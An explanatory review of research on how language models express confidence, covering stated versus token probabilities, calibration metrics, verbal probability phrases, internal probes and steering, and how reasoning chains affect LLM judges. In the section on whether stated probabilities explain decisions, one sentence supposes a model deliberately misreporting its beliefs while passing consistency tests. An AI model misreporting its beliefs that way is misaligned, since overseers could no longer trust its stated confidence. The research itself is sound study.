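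If "supported" comes before "refuted" in four lists out of five, and no other answer appears, the fitted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With five lists per question from GPT-4, this method had an average ECE of 0.069 across six datasets, compared with 0.120 when the share of responses that agreed was used as the confidence.

### Models in 2026

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 new four-option multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so that models can't be trained on them. A quarter of the questions require spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip produces a plausible wrong answer. In the rest, the answer is either a specific word from a well-known book or a fact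 that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model answered the full set three times, giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 for each question. Picking at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. For comparison, the last column below shows a × (1 − a), the score each participant would have got by stating their overall accuracy a for every answer.

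| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. On the Brier score, their main measure, the two tie to three decimal places, and the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. The last column makes a better case for the distinction. By varying its confidence from answer to answer, Opus improved on a constant by 0.079, and Gemini by only 0.040. Gemini reached the same score because it got more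 answers right.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time, even though they answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by a wide margin. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it would have scored much better by stating 55% every time. It was one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release doesn't guarantee good calibration.

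The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. On the questions about unknowable facts, models usually stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, which suggests that some of the answers were guessable.

Newer models do not all err in the same direction. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were correct. Nearly all its confidence ratings were between 90% and 100%. Fable 5 used a wider range of ratings and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

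*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text, which is hard enough that low confidence is usually appropriate. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 14.9%, so it was slightly underconfident. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for about a fifth of the texts, and named the right author for 76% of those. Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were overconfident. Gemini was right 14.8% of the time with an average stated confidence of 22.3%, and DeepSeek was right 5% of the time with an average of 43%.

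The error was much larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. The selection probably widened the gap, because even if a model's estimates are right on average, the problems with the highest estimates will include many that it has overestimated. Still, a gap of 51 percentage points is hard to explain by selection alone, and anyone using these estimates to decide which problems to give the model would have been badly misled.

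### A few favourite numbers

Newer models still tend to state round numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and state its confidence. The model used only eight values (0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98), and it gave exactly 0.95 for more than half of its answers. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up most of the stated confidences, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly.

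Many predictions share the same stated confidence, which limits how precisely a user can set a cutoff. Suppose a company accepts the model's confident answers and sends the rest to a person. If it rejects the least confident 23.6% of predictions, the accepted answers are 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, it must also reject every prediction with the next confidence value, which raises the share rejected to 39.7% and the accuracy to 98.7%.

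A stated confidence is, in effect, another label with a distribution behind it. Where token probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by averaging over the digits:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model writes "95" for two reviews. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. For the second, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. If the units digits average 4 in both cases, the weighted confidences are 91 and 93.5, so the tie disappears. (The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation, and assumes that each digit is a separate token.)

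On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and the company could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting only 28.1% of the predictions. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed, so the main benefit was that thresholds could be set more finely.

Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of predictions rejected and measure the area under the curve. If they join the points with straight lines, they give a method credit for thresholds it doesn't offer. One comparison on Qwen3-32B tested five methods, including one that measured confidence as the share of four samples that agreed. That method ranked first with straight lines and last with steps, which reflect only the thresholds that exist.

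The values a model states most often also depend on the scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked for whole numbers on scales such as 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 40 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, answers from both GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick clustered strongly on round numbers, and the pattern changed with coarser or shifted scales. Confidence values stated on different scales are therefore hard to compare, even after conversion to percentages.

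### What does "unlikely" mean?

Stating confidence in words avoids the false precision of a number like 95, but the model and the reader can understand the same phrase differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of eleven phrases a number from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

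The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, and gave nearly the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other phrases higher numbers than people did. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, though people disagree widely about the word.

The numbers people give for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85, while the models' add up to about 96. Exact opposites would add up to 100, so the models are more consistent than people here. Models gave higher numbers than people did for both positive and negative phrases. The excess was about two percentage points greater for the negative ones, though Petridis and colleagues consider this difference suggestive at best.

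If models also write "unlikely" for higher probabilities than readers have in mind, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will underestimate the risk, even if the model's estimate was correct. The study doesn't quite show that this happens, because it tested the phrases in isolation, with one prompt wording, rather than phrases the models had chosen in real answers.

A separate test checked whether the models were consistent with themselves. Each model received a number, gave a phrase for it, and then put a number on that phrase in a new query. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. The lowest possible average error for a model that uses only 15 different values is about 1.7 points. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly worse than the 25-point average error they would have had by always answering 50.

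Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also caused some new errors. In one case, GPT-5.4 nano's explanation led it to give "impossible" a probability of 90%.

A developer who has questions with known answers can give each confidence phrase a value by measuring how often the model is right when it uses that phrase, without settling what the phrase means to the model or to people. Tian and colleagues did this for GPT-4. On the science questions, the measured values gave an ECE of 0.028 on held-out answers, compared with 0.148 for values from a survey of people.

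## Do stated confidence and token probabilities agree?

A model's stated confidence in an answer often differs from its token confidence, and researchers disagree about which is the better guide. In 2023, Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence over agreement among samples, while Xiong and colleagues favoured agreement among samples.

Recent work is just as divided. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Token confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence. But Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found token confidence better in four larger models answering multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for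 stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also favours token probabilities, and reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state close to the maximum for more than 90% of their answers.

Some of these results are compatible, because a signal can have a poor ECE and a good AUROC, and because the two 2023 studies compared stated confidence with repeated samples rather than with token probabilities. But even studies that use the same measure on the same answers could reach opposite conclusions, because token confidence depends on which tokens are used to calculate it.

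### The text before the answer

The scoring context is the text before an answer when someone reads the answer's token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang measured how much this context matters. They tested five open post-trained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU (a set of exam questions), which gave 20 pairs of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right.

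Kim and Kang then changed only the text before the guess, keeping the guess, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed. They remeasured the guess's token confidence after each change, taking the geometric mean across tokens when a guess had more than one. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

| Text before the guess | Mean token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
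| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The same, but with "Answer:" as the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| A request for a short guess and nothing else | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so it was higher than that of token confidence after the bare question and lower after the original prompt. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 settings on AUROC and in 8 on ECE, counting only changes beyond sampling error.

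AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranking, so the rise means that some answers changed rank.

Differences in phrasing probably explain this. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia names Canberra 90% of the time, but usually in a full sentence, so the one-word reply "Canberra" has a probability of only 9%. On a harder question, it gives a certain wrong name half the time, often as a single word, and that one-word reply has a probability of 20%. With no instruction about length, the wrong answer has the higher token confidence. If the model is told to give only a short guess, the probabilities become roughly 90% and 50%, and the right answer has the higher token confidence.

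Kim and Kang did not test this explanation, but their results fit it. Most of the improvement came with the instruction to give only a short guess, and the request for a probability barely changed the ranking. When they turned SciQ and MMLU into multiple-choice tests, in which even the simplest prompt asked for a single letter, there was no clear switch on AUROC. In versions of the models without post-training, which have had less training in replying in full sentences, the AUROC of token confidence rose in only 9 of the 20 settings.

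The switches on ECE have a simpler cause. Token confidence was usually too low after the bare question and always too high, on average, after the original prompt. For example, a model might have a token confidence of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, and a stated confidence of 0.9. If it answers 70% of the questions correctly, token confidence is off by 0.55 after the bare question and 0.03 after the original prompt, while stated confidence is off by 0.20. Stated confidence is then more accurate than token confidence after the bare question but less accurate after the original prompt. If the model answers only 30% correctly, token confidence is off by 0.15 and 0.43, and stated confidence is off by 0.60, so stated confidence is less accurate in both contexts.

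The shift was at least as large in four bigger open models, one of them with 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or answers that follow written reasoning.

Kim and Kang compared two guesses from the same model, one written under the original prompt and the other under a request for a short guess only. The two had almost the same token confidence when scored after the bare question, but when scored after the original prompt, the guess written under that prompt was 0.187 higher on average. This is unsurprising, because greedy decoding had picked that guess for its high probabilities in that context. They conclude that no context is neutral and recommend reading token confidence in the prompt where it will be used. A threshold that works in that prompt may not suit answers written under another.

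### Rating a supplied answer

Stated confidence also has weaknesses. In another test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply themselves and let the model add only the probability.

TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The main form received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. The main form is also closer to how the models write, matching 77% of their correct answers, compared with 18% for the alternative.

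On average, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two tied in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. The models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, though they did give absurd answers low confidence, averaging 0.18 for answers taken from unrelated questions.

When a model answered a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't identify who had written the answer, so the models may have favoured answers to which they already assigned a high probability, rather than recognised their own.

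Kim and Kang used their results to write a checklist for comparing stated and token confidence. In the table, the "gap" is the difference between the two signals on the same measure.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | An answer tends to score higher in the context that produced it |
| Whether the token score and the verdict both concern the model's own answer | Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead cut mean token confidence from 0.732 to 0.273 after the original prompt |
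| The full text before the answer, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts | Changing it moved the gap by 0.287 on ECE and 0.189 on AUROC |
| How the token probabilities were combined | Using only the first token moved the ECE gap by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The rule for counting an answer as correct, and the answer format | Demanding an exact match moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt |
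| A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE | ECE depends on how often the model is right |
| How ECE was estimated, including the bins | Other estimators moved the gap by up to 0.027 |
| Intervals for the gap | On AUROC, 13 settings seemed to switch, but the intervals supported only 8 |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Two correct forms of the same answer differed by 0.114 in stated confidence |

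Conventions in earlier work vary widely. Kim and Kang looked at 12 published comparisons, which used 15 methods in total. Nine of the methods took their probabilities from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six from a prompt that did. For four of the 15, readers had to infer part of the context. Kim and Kang chose the comparisons by hand, so these counts don't measure how common each practice is.

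### Completing a text or answering a question

The form of a request can also affect whether a model uses information at all. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) presents the same facts both as a multiple-choice question about a probability and as an unfinished text in which the next word would be the outcome. With the unfinished text, the researchers could read the probability of each outcome from its tokens. The 2026 version covers ten open models from 2024 and 2025.

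In one example, 18% of a hospital's healthcare workers are employed in surgical wards. Burnout affects 8% of them and 16% of the other workers, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%. For Sam, who works somewhere in the hospital, the probabilities are

burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%

anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%

When Llama-3.3-70B was asked for the probability that Sam suffers from anxiety, it chose the correct option, 11%, with a probability of 99.96%. But when it completed a sentence about what Sam was most likely to suffer from, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. It then correctly worked out the probability of each condition and still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

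Mondal and colleagues found similar failures across about 1,300 scenarios with dice, coins, arbitrary choices and medical statistics. The models usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly but often favoured an unlikely outcome when they completed the text. Llama-3.3-70B gave the six faces of a die nearly equal probabilities for a single roll, but not when the text mentioned an earlier roll, which should have made no difference. When a text described two options, A and B, as equally likely, the models gave A a probability of 0.72 to 0.99.

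The two tasks are not always equally hard. The question about Sam required one calculation, while the completion required the model to calculate the odds of each condition and compare them before producing the next word. Since the completion had to name the most likely condition, a model that had done the sums should have put nearly all its probability on "burnout". The 99.08% therefore shows a confident mistake rather than an estimate of Sam's risk. The dice and the equal options are better evidence that token probabilities can differ from odds the model has just read.

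### Signals inside the network

A model's hidden vectors might show why its outputs disagree. Miao and Ungar looked for two signals in these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

To find a signal of accuracy, they had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the hidden vector at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share.

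For stated confidence, they used a prompt that asked the model how likely it was to solve the problem, without solving it, and trained a second probe to predict the number it would write. Each probe multiplies the entries of the hidden vector by a list of weights, which we can treat as a direction in space. To compare two directions u and v, Miao and Ungar used the cosine of the angle between them:

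cos = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

This measure is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two probes in Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Because the directions are nearly at right angles, moving the hidden vector along one hardly changes the other probe's output. A network could therefore raise its stated confidence with almost no change in the signal that predicts its accuracy.

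Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a cosine near zero is not very remarkable. The two signals could also still be correlated across questions, just as people with long arms tend to have long legs even though arm length and leg length are separate measurements. Miao and Ungar therefore checked further, using ten directions for each signal. The strongest correlation they could find between the two sets was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and reached 0.40 at its highest, so the signals were weakly related.

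The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar tried another way of finding the directions, subtracting the average vector for low values from the average for high ones. With this method, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt they print puts the rating before the solution, so written reasoning is not an obvious cause.

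They then tried to correct the stated numbers by steering. They asked the model each question with 11 different notes, from warnings that it was probably wrong to encouragement to trust itself, and subtracted the average hidden vector behind low ratings from the average behind high ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the hidden vector changed the confidence the model stated. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on MATH was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% with it.

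To calibrate the model, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then chose the amount of steering that would make the model's average rating match it. The ECE on MATH fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method takes a lot of compute because these figures use the average of 50 steered ratings per question.

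Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need but fail to express it in their stated confidence. Steering shows that the confidence direction affects the stated number, but the improvement in calibration comes from the probe, and a developer could display the probe's estimate without steering. The probe learned from thousands of graded answers, so it could have picked up features that correlate with difficulty, such as a problem's topic or length, even if the network never uses them to estimate its chance of being right. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that training on labels brings in outside information, which makes it hard to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief.

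Other evidence suggests that stated confidence is more than a habit of writing high numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence ratings that Gemma 3 27B gave to answers it had already produced. When they replaced the hidden vector at the line break after a high-rated answer with the one from a low-rated answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The vector must therefore carry information about confidence, even though the request for a rating comes later. It also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone.

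Gemma's ratings were clearly related to whether its answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.71. This is compatible with Miao and Ungar's results, because their models were smaller and rated their chances of being right before answering, when they had less to judge than a model that has just written an answer.

### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

Another way to test a stated probability is to see whether the model acts on it. Yamin and colleagues gave four medical tasks to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

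Their first test checks whether the stated probability includes everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. Let p be the stated probability, a the decision, and θ the truth (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not). Then

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of a condition for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, 20 of whom have it. Only 10 of the other 60 do. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the model fails the test because its diagnoses distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, which a constant 0.3 cannot do.

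The second test checks whether decisions move in the right direction as p rises. Let q(a, p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model chooses a, and let d(a) be how much more valuable that choice is when the condition is present than when it is absent. For a diagnosis of the condition, d is presumably high. The sum

Σ q(a, p) × d(a)

over all the choices should never fall as p rises. The researchers do not need to know the model's values. They look for any set of values that satisfies the rule, and the model fails only if there is none.

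Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some roughly rational decision-maker could hold the stated probabilities as beliefs and make the same choices. ("Roughly rational" allows for some randomness in choosing the option with the highest expected value.)

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability, with and without the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other three models. The models tend to state round numbers, which may account for part of this reduction.

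The second test went better. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with decisions that sometimes stayed the same as p rose, and only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever clearly moved the wrong way. For the stronger models, then, the stated probability is a useful but incomplete explanation of what they do. Even a perfect result would not prove that a model holds the belief it states, because a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

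Kumaran compared how well stated confidence and token confidence predict whether a model will keep its answer. After the model had answered a question and rated its confidence, a new prompt showed it the answer and let it either commit to that answer, which an imaginary user would then see, or replace it with "I don't know". In all eight combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. For token confidence, the same difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14.

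A simple threshold could produce this result. If a model commits whenever its confidence is high enough, stated confidence will predict the choice well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. On these results, high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right. Kumaran interprets it as a sign of readiness to commit.

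Whether to commit should also depend on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering pays only when the probability of being right exceeds

λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold for answering is 0.5 when a wrong answer loses one point and 0.9 when it loses nine. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) put these kinds of penalties in the prompt and found that models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence was often informative, and a simple rule based on it would have avoided large losses when penalties were high. This is compatible with Kumaran's result, because confidence can predict which answers a model will withhold even if the threshold for withholding them doesn't change with the penalty.

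### What can "the model's confidence" mean?

Token probabilities are arguably the closest thing a model has to degrees of belief. They determine what the model writes, and they exist whether or not anyone asks for a rating, so the model can't misreport them. Mondal and colleagues suggest reading the probability of an outcome in a text as the model's credence in it. In Kumaran's experiments, token confidence also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

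The main difficulty is that models assign token probabilities to particular wordings, rather than to the claims that beliefs are about. *Are language models rational?* partly addresses this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent answers. But Kim and Kang's results raise a further problem. Asking for a short guess can raise the probability of "Canberra" several times over, even though the request contains no evidence about Australia and so shouldn't change anyone's belief about its capital. The fault may lie in how the probabilities were read. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings, or using Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), might give a steadier value, but Kim and Kang tested neither.

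Those who prefer stated confidence point out that it is about the claim itself and that people can get it from closed models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that users rely on what a model states and on behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer, while token probabilities matter more to developers and to systems that decide automatically when to abstain. The work on Gemma supports the case for stated confidence, since it traces the stated number to the network's internal evaluation of the answer. But stated confidence also changes for irrelevant reasons, such as which correct form of a name the answer uses.

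Stated confidence and token probabilities disagree often enough in current language models that "the model's confidence" has no clear meaning until someone names the measure and the prompt. We can usually speak of a person's degree of belief because what people say, how they bet and how readily they act roughly agree. For judging whether a model's answer is right, the better measure is whichever has best separated right from wrong answers on similar questions under the same prompt. There is more reason to use stated confidence when predicting whether the model will stand by its answer.

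If a model's token confidence in an answer is 0.99 and its stated confidence is 0.6, the two numbers alone don't show which is closer to the truth. The best evidence is how often the model was right in earlier cases with a similar pair of values.

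## What happens to uncertainty when a model reasons before answering?

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, the label's token often has a probability near 1. A second attempt at the same question may end in a different label, also with a probability near 1.

### A sum over chains of reasoning

Researchers call the text that a model writes on the way to an answer a chain of thought, or chain for short. The label's token comes after the chain, so its probability is P(label | question, chain), which applies only to the chain that the model happened to write. The overall probability of the label is a sum over all the chains it could have written:

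P(label | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(label | question, chain)

Suppose a model has to decide whether a comment is abusive. In 70% of its chains it treats the comment as an insult, and then gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. In the other 30% it treats the comment as a joke between friends, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.01. Then

P(yes) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

Someone who reads a single response doesn't see this number, only a "yes" or "no" with a probability of about 0.99. The label's entropy is 0.89 bits over all the chains but 0.08 bits once the chain is fixed, so about nine-tenths of the uncertainty is about which chain the model will write. That uncertainty appears in the token probabilities before the label, perhaps where the model chooses between "insult" and "joke".

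We can estimate the split between answers by sampling several chains. If we sample 20 chains at a temperature of 1, about 14 should end in "yes", giving a sampled confidence of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10. Greedy decoding would follow the same chain every time, so it would not show the split.

Written reasoning can therefore hide how uncertain a model is about a comment, even from someone who reads the label's probability. Suppose 70% of the chains for the first comment end in "yes" and 95% of those for a second comment do, always with a probability of 0.99 on the label. If we sample one chain for each comment, both will get "yes" at 0.99 about two-thirds of the time. We have to sample many chains for each comment to see the difference.

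When a model reasons before answering, a probability near 1 on its final answer can be a fair summary of its uncertainty. On an easy arithmetic problem, nearly every chain of reasoning reaches the same answer, so the probability at the end of one chain is close to the answer's total probability across all possible chains. A single chain doesn't show whether the others would agree. The total probability can also differ from the probability the model gives when it answers directly, because the reasoning may turn up something that a direct answer misses.

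### Judges that explain their scores

Wang and colleagues' analysis of tied scores used judges that gave no reasoning, but they also tested having the judges write a brief explanation before each score. They measured the spread of each score distribution by its standard deviation, after rescaling the scores from a range of 1 to 9 to a range of 0 to 1. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, the average spread was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without one, or about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the original scale. The spread was smaller with an explanation in every setting they measured, for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

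They attribute the loss to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. However, they read the score distribution after a single greedily decoded explanation, so they measured only the spread within one chain. Combining scores from many explanations might have recovered some of the lost spread.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The table shows how often each judge favoured the response that people preferred on RewardBench. The judges either scored the two responses separately or saw both and chose between them, and all the figures use the mean of the judge's distribution.

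| Judge | Separate scores (with / without explanation) | Direct choice (with / without explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% / 88.0% | 88.6% / 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% / 79.3% | 74.2% / 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% / 72.1% | 63.9% / 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% / 75.2% | 69.7% / 48.8% |

Writing an explanation first made all four judges less accurate when they scored responses separately, but it helped the three small judges choose directly between two responses. Without an explanation, Prometheus-2-7B chose no better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is hard enough for a small model that the benefit of reasoning through the comparison outweighs the information lost from the model's probability distribution.

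The trade-off is clearest in GPT-4o's separate scores. Adding an explanation raised the accuracy of its most likely score from 84.0% to 85.1% but lowered the accuracy of the mean of its score distribution from 88.0% to 87.4%. Across the four judges, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 percentage points, but that of the most likely score by only 1.4. These results come from one prompt per task and from models from 2024 or earlier, which lacked the training in long reasoning that newer models receive.

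### When the reasoning has already settled the verdict

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examined a case in which the second choice matters a great deal. Four judges read a claim and a set of evidence from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and chose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting".

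The judges were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. On 150 claims labelled "conflicting", they chose "supports" or "refutes" between 21% and 48% of the time, even though the prompt described "conflicting" in detail and gave three examples of it.

Xu checked the token probabilities in 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b to see whether "conflicting" was a close second when the model chose another verdict. The chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the model took one side of a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was missing from the 20 most probable tokens.

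The model could still have been uncertain between "refutes" and "conflicting" while it was writing the explanation. The answer format required the explanation to come before the verdict, and after an explanation that ends by saying the evidence refutes the claim, "refutes" is almost the only word that fits. "Conflicting" could have a probability below 0.00002 after this explanation and still be the verdict 40% of the time if the model answered the same prompt repeatedly, writing a new explanation each time.

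Xu did not sample repeated explanations for each claim, but ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with the same prompt and greedy decoding. The verdicts differed on 22% of the 279 claims, even though every verdict from the service that returned token probabilities had a probability of at least 0.99998. Tiny numerical differences between computers can make greedy decoding produce a different chain of reasoning, so some of these disagreements may come from points early in the explanation where two tokens were almost equally likely. But 28 verdicts changed from one side to "conflicting" between the first service and the second, and only five changed the other way, which suggests that the services also ran the model differently in some systematic way.

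To test whether the judges could detect the conflicts they had not reported, Xu gave them the same claims and evidence in a new conversation. The new prompt asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quoted passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly taken one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Where they had correctly taken one side, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively.

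Xu measured token probabilities on a different judge, gpt-oss-120b. On the new question, it recognised only 56% of the conflicts it had labelled "conflicting", so Xu set its results aside as unreliable, along with Mistral Small 4's. In another test, which did include gpt-oss-120b, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its list in view. In 27 of the 58 cases where gpt-oss-120b still took one side of a conflicting claim, its list contained evidence for the other side. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the share was again about two-thirds.

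Writing the list first reduced the errors for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%. However, it also called one-sided evidence "conflicting" 20% of the time, up from 9%, so much of the change was a general shift towards that label.

These findings have two limitations. Asking directly about conflict draws attention to it, so a "yes" shows that the judge can recognise the conflict, but not that this recognition affected the original verdict. The dataset's labels are also open to dispute. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one judged three to be truly conflicting and the other chose two different ones.

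### Does reasoning make judges more accurate?

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning clearly helped small models judge which of two responses was better. They tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning first. The models chose between pairs of responses from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders.

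| Category | 4B model without reasoning | 4B model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by an average of 10.5 percentage points and used about 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. Safety was an exception, because a written list of criteria raised accuracy to 95.3% without any reasoning. The smallest model stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even when it reasoned.

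Reasoning also made the 4B judge harder to sway. Jayarao and colleagues changed the order of the responses, made the worse response longer, or added irrelevant statements, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one response. Across these tests, the judge kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without it.

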